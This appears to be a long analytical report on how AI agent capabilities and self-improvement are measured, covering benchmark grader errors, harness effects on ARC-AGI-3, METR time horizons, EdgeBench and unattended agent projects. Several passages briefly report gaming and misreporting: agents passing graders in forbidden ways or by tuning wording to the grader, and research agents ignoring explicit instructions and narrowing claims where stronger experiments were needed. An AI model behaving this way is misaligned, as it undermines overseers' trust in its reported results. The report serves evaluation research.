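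The two largest categories of failure are hard to tell apart. An agent that repeats itself because it can't think of an alternative has a planning problem, while one that has a workable plan but repeats a step because it doesn't notice that its click did nothing has a feedback problem. The two AI judges agreed only moderately about causes. But however the cases are divided between these two categories, together they account for 56 of the 122 real failures, so nearly half involved an agent stuck in repetition.

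Software could catch many of these cases with little computation by checking for repeated actions on an unchanged screen. Dong and colleagues suggest this but haven't tested it, and slow-loading pages would cause false alarms. The web runs come from a collection published in 2025, so newer agents may fail for other reasons.

### Why the audit cannot correct a score

The audit covered only runs marked as failures, so it does not show that agents are better than their scores suggest. Some runs marked as passes must also have been marked wrongly, and each of those inflates the score.

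If an agent passes 50 of 100 tasks but graders wrongly rejected 10.7% of its 50 failures, it should have about 5 more passes. If graders also wrongly accepted 10.7% of its 50 passes, the two errors would cancel. The published score is too low if they wrongly accepted fewer than that, and too high if they wrongly accepted more.

For an agent that passes 86 of 100 tasks, correcting false failures at the same rate would add only 1.5 passes. If more than 1.7% of its passes were false, they would outnumber the false failures and its score would be too high. False passes therefore matter more as scores rise, but auditors have examined them less than false failures.

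The rate of false failures probably also varies by agent. If five of a benchmark's 100 tasks had graders that rejected every correct answer, a weak agent that failed 60 tasks would have at most five wrong verdicts among those failures, or 8%. A strong agent that failed only 15 tasks could have the same five, or 33%. Applying the 15.3% figure to the latest models would therefore require a new audit.

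A grader that checks only the final result can falsely pass an agent that produced the right file in a way the task forbids. To estimate how often false passes happen, auditors would have to replay a sample of passes in the same way. Dong and colleagues say this second audit remains to be done. Without it, readers can't tell from their results whether scores on these five benchmarks are too high or too low overall.

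When the same grader scores an agent before and after a change, the grader's errors partly cancel. They don't cancel if the change taught the agent to use wording or file formats that the grader scores higher, because the agent's score would then rise without its work improving.

### One model with two scores

Even when the tasks and graders are sound, a score depends on the harness. ARC-AGI-3, which tests agents on unfamiliar games where they must discover even the goal, shows how much. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the human standard used in scoring. The foundation tested about 500 members of the public and compares an agent's number of actions on each level with the median for the people who finished it.

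OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48%, even though people can solve all of the benchmark's games.

Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in a harness adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% in the standard one. The two harnesses differ mainly in what the model can remember. In the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The adapted harness also preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and uses compaction, which summarises long histories.

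OpenAI had tested both features in July on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again from its notes and past moves. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and turning on compaction raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output. Lehmann and Vahdati reported the same 38.3% for this model in their simple harness, so that harness seems to have had both settings on.

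GPT-6 Astra's scores depended more on the harness than on the level of reasoning effort. ARC Prize tested the model, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, on unpublished games at six levels of reasoning effort. It scored between 17.5% and 62.7% in the standard harness and between 96.7% and 99.9% in the adapted one. The best adapted run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the best standard run.

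The standard harness tests every company's model under the same conditions. ARC Prize also argues that it gives a model all the information needed to solve each game, and that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to manage with it. OpenAI replies that the harness removes memory features its models learned to rely on in training. ChatGPT and Codex users have those features, so a test without them underestimates what the products can do.

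Both arguments have merit, and the right score depends on its use. The adapted score is more useful for choosing a product, because it comes closer to how the product runs. For a comparison between companies, common conditions are better, provided they lower each model's score by about the same amount. That is doubtful here, because in Faisal's figures GPT-6.2 Astra loses about 30 points in the standard harness, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon loses 48, falling from 97.5% to 49.8%. Argon may be worse at taking notes, or the common interface may suit it badly, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which.

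The Decoder describes a similar dispute over the July results, about whether the standard harness used an older type of OpenAI interface that lacked features of Anthropic's. Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the standard harness with 81.2%. GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% came from a different setup, so a reader who compared the two scores would wrongly rank Astra first in the standard harness, the only setup for which both models' scores are known here.

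According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including the site's own, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% in the adapted harness with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% in the standard one. When both models used the standard harness, Astra's lead was 55 points instead of 92, which is still very large but over a third smaller than reported.

ARC Prize now publishes both scores with labels. Claims of self-improvement need the same care, because an agent could almost triple its score just by switching on these two settings.

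### Tests that rewrite their own tasks

A test can't measure further progress once an agent scores 100% on it. ARC Prize is responding by building a new test, ARC-AGI-4, which Faisal says it hopes to launch in early 2027. Wang, Tong and colleagues (2026) automate the creation of new tests in *Self-Evolving Evaluation Environments for Computer-Use Agents*. Their system, CUA-SEE, analyzes how agents perform on a set of desktop tasks, then writes harder versions and new graders.

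The new tasks come from 100 OSWorld tasks rewritten over four rounds. Each new version must keep the central demand of its parent task but may add items, stricter precision, extra steps or an unused feature of the software. For example, a task with a single target might become one with a dozen targets across several views. The system rejects any version that would need more than 85% of the 50 steps an agent may take, or whose result a grader couldn't observe.

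When a task changes, the system keeps the grader's checks that still apply, modifies or removes the others, and adds checks for new requirements. One AI agent writes the grader while another, which can't see that work, produces a correctly finished version of the task. The grader should fail the starting state and pass the finished one. This guards against graders that pass everything and against impossible tasks, which people had to find by hand in OSWorld.

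To test the graders, people judged 400 runs by one agent, Kimi K2.6, and agreed with the automatic verdict 84% of the time. Given how often each side passed a run, they would have agreed about 56% of the time by chance. Agreement rose from 81% to 89% over the rounds, perhaps partly because the tasks got harder, and two judges agree more easily when nearly every run fails. Most disagreements arose where the grader couldn't read the software's full state or checked only some of the requirements. Unchecked requirements can produce false passes, which the audit of failures didn't measure. The 84% figure doesn't show how common they are either, because it combines them with false failures.

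The tasks became much harder. Averaged over five agents, strict completion was 78% on the original tasks, 36% after one round of rewriting and 16% after four. Part of the drop from 78% to 36% comes from a change of grader, since the original tasks kept OSWorld's own grader. The partial score fell from 60.6% in the first round to 47.5% in the fourth. The rewritten tasks used 3.65 times as many distinct software operations as the originals.

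The drawback is that scores can now be compared only within the same round. Kimi's partial score fell from 66.6% in the second round to 53.6% in the fourth, although the model hadn't changed. An agent that had improved between rounds could still have scored lower. Rankings also changed. GPT-5.5 had the lowest strict completion of the five agents on the original tasks, at 68%, but by the third round it led with 32%, and no other agent exceeded 22%.

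Wang and colleagues argue that comparisons across rounds remain fair because the virtual machines, the rules for rating difficulty and the checks on new graders stay fixed. They kept two agents, GPT-5.5 and Qwen 3.7 Plus, out of the rewriting process to test whether the new tasks merely exploited the weaknesses of the three agents that guided it. From the first round to the fourth, partial scores fell by an average of 12.7 points for the excluded agents and 13.4 for the guiding agents, which suggests that the later rounds did not merely exploit those weaknesses. The evidence is less clear for the first rewriting, after which the guiding agents lost about 20 points and the excluded agents about 13.

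This evidence suggests that the tasks became harder for agents in general, but it doesn't provide a common scale for comparing scores between rounds. Building one would require running older agents on each new round or keeping a fixed group of tasks in every round. Running older agents becomes expensive as they accumulate, and companies often withdraw old models. Fixed tasks eventually become too easy or leak into training data. For a before-and-after test of self-improvement, the simplest solution is to run the changed agent and its frozen control on the same round, with the same graders.

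## Tests with long tasks and expert judgement

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, puts easy and hard tasks on a common scale by measuring how long they take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's time horizon as the time skilled people need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Researchers can add harder tasks without resetting the scale, as long as someone has timed people doing them.

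### How METR computes a time horizon

The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the answers. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure.

1. METR hires professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. Where reliable times are missing, METR uses experts' estimates or the times of people who tested the task for faults.
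2. METR chooses and adjusts a harness on a small separate set of tasks, then has the agent attempt each main task six times. Software and human reviewers look for grader shortcuts and correct the scores.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task.
4. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

If t is the time a person needs, the predicted chance of success is:

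p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The other number, β, sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for t gives the horizon at any level of reliability, in the form used in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026):

t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

A two-hour time horizon doesn't mean that the agent works alone for two hours, since agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A thousand one-hour maths problems also wouldn't count as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one.

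### Why 50% is not enough for a user

People who delegate a task usually need it to succeed more than half the time, and the horizon shrinks quickly as the required reliability rises. In December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. A curve through those two points implies a 63% chance of success on a two-hour task, and 90% reliability only on tasks of about seven minutes.

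In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam gives a later estimate of the 80% time horizon, about 4 hours, read from METR's chart for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from early 2026. This estimate isn't current, because METR has since introduced harder tasks and tested newer models.

METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR finds that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, so the choice of threshold affects estimates of what a model can do today much more than estimates of how fast models are improving.

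Agents are more consistent on individual tasks than the 50% figure suggests. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always solved about a third, always failed another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. The macOS agents described earlier showed the same pattern. A user who learns which jobs suit an agent can therefore expect it to succeed on them much more than half the time.

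### Are the tasks realistic?

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the tasks are too contrived for the measure to reveal much about real work. METR itself had listed some of the differences from real work that Witkin relies on: a program scores every task, the agent never has to deal with other agents, and few tasks penalize mistakes or require careful use of a limited resource.

METR accepts much of this. It advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project could do in two hours. It has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when the work is graded as a whole. For example, METR's *Notas de investigación*, the Spanish version of its list of research notes, reports that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the agents' changes that passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified,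 a benchmark of repairs to real software. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) similarly estimates that the company's agents completed only 46% of its own two-to-four-hour research tasks in October.

METR's main reply is that the trend holds in other fields, where it found similar exponential growth but very different absolute horizons. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) leaves a benchmark out of its main analysis if, for most models, the odds of failure rise by a factor of less than 1.28 with each doubling of task length, because human working time is then too poor a guide to difficulty for the method to work.

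The reply supports METR's claim of rapid growth better than it supports any specific time horizon in hours. A horizon measured on software tasks does not indicate what length of expense claim or visa application an agent can handle.

### Are there enough long tasks?

Long tasks are expensive to build and time, so METR has had few of them, which can affect its estimates. *How to game the METR plot* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original study, solved about 60% of the tasks that take people one to two hours and none of those that take two to four. The curve fitted across that sudden drop gave a 50% horizon of 59 minutes.

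In January 2026, METR enlarged the task set with *Time Horizon 1.1*, which raised the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31 and fixed or removed flawed tasks. Most of the new time-horizon estimates fell within the old confidence intervals.

Models were soon solving many of the longer tasks too. According to the blog post *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, the set included 19 software engineering tasks of more than eight hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. So few tasks were too hard for the model that METR could only roughly estimate the task length at which it fails half the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. At METR's latest estimate of the growth rate, models would take about 13 months to progress from the bottom of that range to the top.

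METR computes these intervals by repeatedly resampling its data at random, first the families of related tasks, then the tasks within them, then the attempts. This avoids treating similar tasks as independent evidence, but it doesn't correct for errors in how the curve is fitted to the data. In March 2026, METR fixed a curve-fitting error that had inflated recent models' horizons, and some fell by as much as 20%. Earlier models' horizons changed less, so the error had also slightly exaggerated the growth in horizons over time. In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

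### Are the human times right?

Witkin also objects that the human times come from a very small and biased sample. METR thinks the times are probably too long, because its testers know less about each task than people who do such work every day. Naam estimates that an expert in the particular field could be up to ten times faster than a generally skilled programmer.

If every human time were ten times too long, the correct horizons would be a tenth of those reported, a difference of about a year of progress at the current rate, but the doubling time would stay the same. The doubling time would change only if the error varied with task length. It might, because METR averages only the times of people who succeed. Slow workers who give up on a long task are left out of the average, which makes the task seem shorter than it is.

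Another criticism is that METR may underrate the models. People also fail more often as tasks get longer, so a fixed 50% or 80% success rate becomes a stricter standard relative to human performance. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes comparing a model's success rate with people's on the same tasks. METR gives its human success rates little weight because the testers had weak incentives to finish long tasks. If they gave up on tasks they could have done, the proposed comparison would overstate the models' ability relative to people's.

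### The November 2026 update

In an update of 20 November 2026, METR used a new set of harder tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. Public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who attempted them.

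A rough check gives a slightly slower rate. Going from 59 minutes in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026 takes nearly five doublings in 20 months, or one about every 4.2 months. The two figures come from different sets of tasks, so this check can't replace METR's estimate, but even the slower rate means growth of more than sevenfold a year.

The growth alone is not evidence of self-improvement. METR compares different models that companies trained one after another, and the trend would look the same whether people or agents had improved them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much agents contributed at one company.

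### EdgeBench and learning during a task

METR's curve relates success to the length of the task. *EdgeBench* (July 2026), from the AI research group ByteDance Seed, instead tracks how agents' results improve hour by hour. It contains 134 tasks on which an agent can work for at least 12 hours, including scientific modelling, large software changes, scheduling and routing problems, office work, machine-checked proofs and games. People's recorded effort averaged 57 hours per task. The developers excluded tasks that depend mainly on vision, especially operating graphical software, so the results provide little evidence about mouse-and-keyboard work.

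An agent can get feedback by running its own tests in its workspace, as often as it likes, or by submitting its work to a separate judge. The judge checks the work against hidden cases and returns a score, a verdict or comments, but delays between submissions limit how often the agent can submit. The software also scores the current work at fixed intervals without telling the agent the result.

Five models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, attempted each task three times for 12 hours. On single tasks, progress was irregular, with long plateaus and sudden breakthroughs. Averaged over all the tasks, each model's best score so far followed a smooth curve:

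S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β)

Here t is the time the agent has spent, S_max is the highest score the curve approaches, and t_mid is the time it takes to reach half of S_max. As in METR's formula, β sets the steepness. If β is 1, the agent reaches half of S_max at t_mid, two-thirds at twice that time, and 80% at four times that time, with each further doubling adding less.

The curve accounted for at least 99.7% of the variation in each model's average score. When the researchers fitted it to only the first 6.5 hours, it predicted scores for the remaining 5.5 hours to within about one point on a 100-point scale. It also fitted 28-hour runs on 80 tasks and 72-hour runs on 18 tasks.

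To explain the shape, the researchers treat a task as a network of small achievements, where unlocking one makes related ones easier. In the simplest version, the rate of progress is proportional to the share already unlocked times the share still locked, so progress starts slowly, speeds up, then slows when little is left to unlock. The model assumes this rate applies per doubling of elapsed time instead of per hour, and that assumption accounts for much of the slowdown.

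The close fit is less remarkable than it sounds, because a best-so-far score can never fall and averaging over hundreds of runs smooths out the jumps. Three other S-shaped curves fitted almost as well, with typical errors of about 0.40 points compared with 0.39 for this formula, so the data give little reason to prefer it. The forecast from the first 6.5 hours is stronger evidence of a regular pattern.

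A best-so-far score also tends to rise with the number of attempts, even if the agent learns nothing. To rule this out, the researchers compared continuous work with independent restarts. Continuous work did better, so the agents benefited from their earlier experience on the task. However, the same judge provides both feedback and scores, so part of the gain could still come from adapting to the judge.

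Learning within a single task is not lasting self-improvement. An agent might spend 12 hours on a program for planning delivery routes and raise the program's score from 40 to 70, but if the next task starts with a clean workspace, the agent has no record of what worked.

ByteDance Seed also reports that agents' learning speed has doubled about every three months, based on leading models released since September 2025. That period is only about ten months, or three doublings. Because the comparison is between models, it shows that newer models learn faster during a task, not that any agent taught itself to learn faster. The rate is close to METR's 3.6 months, but the two studies measure different things, so neither confirms the other.

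### METR's judgement tasks

Tasks with checkable answers are easier to grade and to train on. Developers can automatically reward a model for code that passes its tests, but rewarding a good choice of research direction is harder because its value may take months to become clear. METR therefore included tasks that require judgement in its November update. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

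In another task, models designed new tests for AI systems and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to the press account, METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The account also attributes more favourable ratings to METR, which place newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These ratings are the better guide because they show how close the designs came to METR's standard. They suggest that models have improved from a low level, which agrees with Kinniment and colleagues' finding that models are also getting better at tasks that are hard to score.

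No doubling time exists for this kind of work. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

### Shadow evaluations of research ability

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested judgement over a whole research project. They gave an agent the central question of an unpublished paper and asked that paper's authors to grade its answer as they would a conference submission. In this design, which they call a shadow evaluation, the agent can't find the answer online, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

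The usual alternative is to submit AI-written papers to conferences for anonymous review, which is a noisy test. When the machine learning conference NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that a repeat of the process would reject about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the acceptances, which has the same effect as reporting the best of several benchmark scores.

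The experiment used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One, Personas, was about the characters that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other, TabPFN, sought a way to detect when new data no longer resemble the tabular data on which a model bases its predictions. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 ran in OpenClaw with six days, $3,000 for model calls, separate credits for computing experiments, and web access. The six days included a 24-hour extension, which the researchers granted after the agents submitted drafts that fell below their own standard.

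The graders rejected both papers.

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |
| Grader's confidence | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |

The agents did the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and people had to fix only one technical fault, a bug in OpenClaw. The researchers had asked colleagues for predictions beforehand, and 9 of the 11 who answered this question expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. The graders also found the initial hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

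The agents ran into trouble when those ideas produced weak results. The Personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The TabPFN agent used artificial data to reject six approaches within its first 14 hours, and concluded that the detector it was looking for could not exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this reasoning a "proof by example" fallacy. Neither agent started again, and each left more than half of its model budget unspent.

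The agents could ask a separate AI reviewer for an opinion, and over about 15 rounds of revision it never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of running the better experiment they needed. They also ignored explicit instructions, and both papers exceeded the conference's nine-page limit. The AI reviewer's usefulness is uncertain because it never had a good paper to judge and might have rejected one too.

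OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, working in Codex on the TabPFN question, also ran experiments too small to support its conclusions and made no new contribution. Unlike the first agent, it spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It also found and used real data, while the first agent had relied mostly on artificial data.

Two papers are too few to give a success rate. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Some of the lead researchers were also already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The researchers disclosed this and released the reviews, along with as many of the logs as they could. Bias alone is unlikely to explain the rejections, given the page limits and the AI reviewer's objections. A larger problem is that no human researcher had the same six days for comparison. The original authors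 had months, so the experiment doesn't show how far the agents fall short of people under equal conditions.

The results also go out of date quickly. Kirgis and colleagues published in August 2026 and planned to repeat the test with newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. METR's ratings of AI-designed tests have improved, which is a reason to expect better results, though designing a test is a much smaller job than completing a research project.

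One part of the study bears directly on self-improvement. After the pilot runs, the researchers gave Fable 5 the logs and asked it to rewrite the harness to prevent the same failures. It made sweeping changes based on single examples, and none seemed to address the main problems. In a separate experiment that Kirgis and colleagues cite, Epoch AI let Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro keep notes on what they learned from a complex board game. None played better after 30 games. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had both improved steadily within EdgeBench's tasks, so an agent that learns during one long task may still fail to carry useful lessons into the next.

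## Records of agents working unattended

Companies have left agents alone for days to build something and then published the result. These jobs are larger than most benchmark tasks, but each record describes a single project that someone chose to report. Two software projects from early 2026 show what such records can and cannot establish.

### A C compiler

Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler from scratch, working in parallel on the same code. A compiler translates code into instructions a processor can run. The goal was to compile the Linux kernel, a very large C program that forms the core of the Linux operating system.

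Carlini reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that the agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler that can build Linux 6.9 for three processor families. The work took nearly 2,000 Claude Code sessions and cost $20,000 in model calls, or about 20 cents a line. Fanatical Futurist's *16 Claude Code agents built a new C compiler* (2026) gives the run time as two weeks. Even if all 16 agents worked around the clock, the average session lasted less than three hours, so the agents built the compiler over many fairly short sessions, each starting from the code that earlier ones had left.

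Carlini left the agents to work unguided but prepared a great deal beforehand. *Link* (sahilds1, 2026), a summary of the project, reports that Carlini had to design and build the harness, the tests, the working environment and the feedback that let the agents share a codebase. The $20,000 excludes that labour. Good tests are especially important when work passes from one session to the next, because each new session can use them to find what is still broken.

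The compiler can also compile SQLite, Postgres and Redis, three widely used database programs. It has limitations that Carlini tried and failed to remove. For example, it can't produce the 16-bit code that Linux runs first when starting up on an ordinary PC, so another compiler has to produce it.

Chris Lattner, who created the compiler projects LLVM and Clang, published a review of the code. Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, describes him as generally impressed. One lesson Lattner draws is that AI now automates the writing of code, which makes the design and long-term care of software more important. An expert can judge from reading the code whether a compiler has a sensible structure, but measuring how often it mistranslates programs requires running it on many programs that Carlini's tests didn't include.

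### A web browser

In January 2026, Wilson Lin, an engineer at the programming-tools company Cursor, ran hundreds of agents at a time to build a web browser called FastRender. Goldman (2026) reports in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* that the agents worked for a week with no human help. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, announced that the browser "kind of works".

Lin prepared mainly by organising the agents. Planners and sub-planners created tasks, and workers carried them out (Willison, 2026, *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*). At the end of each cycle, a judge agent decided whether the project was complete.

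The agents wrote over a million lines of code. Lin reports that they used trillions of tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, each trillion would cost $1 million, or fifty times what the compiler cost. The real price per token could be well above or below that, since providers charge different rates for reading, writing and repeated text.

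Willison (2026) mentions in *Wilson Lin on FastRender* having tried the browser and published notes and screenshots, so it did run outside Cursor. In a rival project, one engineer with one agent spent three days producing a "very solid basic renderer", the part of a browser that turns a page's code into a picture (Willison, 2026). It had 20,000 lines, about a fiftieth of FastRender's total.

The ratio shows that a million lines of code is poor evidence of a large achievement, and that a skilled engineer's guidance may replace a lot of unattended work. It doesn't measure waste, because the two programs don't do the same amount. Based on the smaller project, Willison made the bolder forecast that a small team with AI assistance will have built a production-grade browser by 2029.

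### What one project can prove

A finished project proves that something is possible. The compiler is strong evidence because its test, whether the kernel builds and starts, is hard to fudge, while "kind of works" is a much vaguer result.

Neither project provides a success rate. One success in one attempt is statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as 5%. Even that figure assumes the company would have published a failure, and people rarely announce failed projects.

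The cause of the projects' success is also uncertain. Carlini used a new model, 16 parallel workers and a carefully built set of tests, and Cursor used a new way of dividing the work. Measuring how much each contributed would require repeating the project without it, which is expensive at $20,000 a run.

Building compilers and browsers also suits agents unusually well. Both have detailed public specifications, and programmers have published free versions of both programs for decades, so the models had probably seen many examples in training. An agent reconciling a company's expense records has neither advantage.

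Nor is either project evidence of self-improvement, because nobody tested whether its lessons helped agents on a second one.

### The tasks that OpenAI's staff delegate

Unlike showcase projects, company records of everyday delegation include failures. In September 2026, OpenAI published its first figures on how its research staff used agents. An AI classifier searched staff sessions for evidence of whether the agent had succeeded and estimated how long the task would take a person. The company left out sessions with uncertain outcomes.

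Success generally rose between January and July, but more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. A November update therefore counted only tasks that agents completed without help. OpenAI reports that success rates rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on two-to-four-hour tasks, and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks.

Rates differ greatly by kind of work. The figures below cover August to mid-October. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) gives OpenAI's rates for communication, analysis and infrastructure. The other rates come from OpenAI's summary.

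| Kind of work | Completed without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% |

These rates may understate what agents could do in a stable workplace. In July, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training, then restored it with tighter security restrictions. Research teams had to change how they worked, and some agents may have failed because of the new restrictions.

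Staff use agents heavily despite the failures. At list prices, the median researcher used more than $600 worth of model calls a day in mid-August and $2,400 in October. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that OpenAI attributes such increases partly to more expensive models and changes in how the agents behave, so spending is a poor measure of work done. Better evidence that the agents are useful is that researchers now post less in an internal channel for asking other teams for technical support, and one team has stopped holding help sessions.

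People can make heavy use of an agent with a low success rate if they can quickly spot and fix its bad results. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that 27 of 28 researchers in an internal poll preferred the latest internal model to a mid-career engineer using a 2024 model. Some also complained of low-quality output that needed close review.

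People still supply most of the direction. Very little of what agents wrote in OpenAI's September data was high-level planning. According to Infobae, researchers working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex. One said that the main idea came from a person but began to work well only after Codex suggested a change.

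### Google's account

*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on the model of that name, concludes that agents have not significantly accelerated the company's AI research and development from end to end, but are automating some components while people remain involved.

The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon* describes a team of Argon agents that found and applied ways to save memory across Google's data centres, freeing more than 300 tebibytes. Like the compiler, this is a single success that Google selected. It doesn't conflict with the report's cautious conclusions, because an agent can save a great deal of memory without making the next model arrive sooner.

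### Naam's case against the benchmark trends

In November 2026, Naam argued in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that company data like these contradict the benchmark trends. Naam calculates that the tasks agents complete 80% of the time are only about nine minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous requests, unsolvable tasks and faulty tools. Benchmark trends imply tasks 41 times longer than Google's and 33 times longer than OpenAI's, and Naam argues that the gap is widening.

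The 33-fold and 41-fold gaps come from comparing different kinds of measures. The benchmark time horizons come from a rule of thumb that converts scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of general ability, rather than from direct measurement by METR. The human times also differ, because METR's testers are new to each task, while OpenAI's classifier estimates the effort of work done inside the company. If specialists were ten times faster, the full advantage Naam allows for, the gaps would shrink to about threefold and fourfold.

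A correction that large may be too generous. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's results to allow for uncertainty in the human times. If those times were systematically wrong by as much as individual people typically differ, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, leaving a gap of at least fourteenfold. Counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28–47% and widen the gap. Agents probably manage much shorter tasks in real work than the benchmark trends imply, but nobody yet knows how much of the 33-fold difference reflects real work and how much reflects differences in how time was measured.

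OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check on growth. Suppose that typical tasks in its two bands take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints. Fitting METR's curve through the success rates for each month gives these task lengths:

| Required success rate | March | October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6 times |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

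At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, horizons would grow by a factor of 3.9 in those seven months. The 50% figure grew somewhat more slowly, doubling about every five months, while the 80% figure barely changed. Naam's claim of much slower growth therefore depends heavily on using the 80% figure. That figure is also less reliable than the 50% one, because it extends a curve fitted to tasks of several hours down to 15-minute tasks.

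An 80% threshold is especially sensitive to failures unrelated to task length. For example, an agent might succeed on half of two-hour tasks and 80% of half-hour tasks (β = 1 in METR's formula). If 15% of requests of every length were impossible because the instructions were unclear or a tool was broken, the agent would have to complete about 94% of the possible requests to reach 80% overall. On the same curve, it would do so only on tasks of seven and a half minutes or less. Its 80% task length would fall to a quarter of what it was, even though its ability hadn't changed. Naam's adjustment addresses this problem, but the size of the adjustment is uncertain.

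### How delegation affects the figures

Staff also choose what to delegate, which can raise or lower the success rates. They keep tasks they don't trust an agent to do, so those tasks never enter the data and the success rate looks better. As agents improve, staff give them harder tasks of the same length, which holds the rate down. A researcher who can correct an agent a minute later may also write a vaguer request than a benchmark designer would, and any correction counts against the agent in the November figures.

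People now ask agents to do longer tasks. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people use Codex, found that the share of individual users who made at least one request for a task that would take a person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. This figure covers users outside OpenAI and counts requests whether or not the agent succeeded. If OpenAI's researchers also began requesting longer tasks, the company's success rates would understate the agents' progress. OpenAI warns that changes in delegation may explain some of its measured gains, and it doesn't know how large the effect is.

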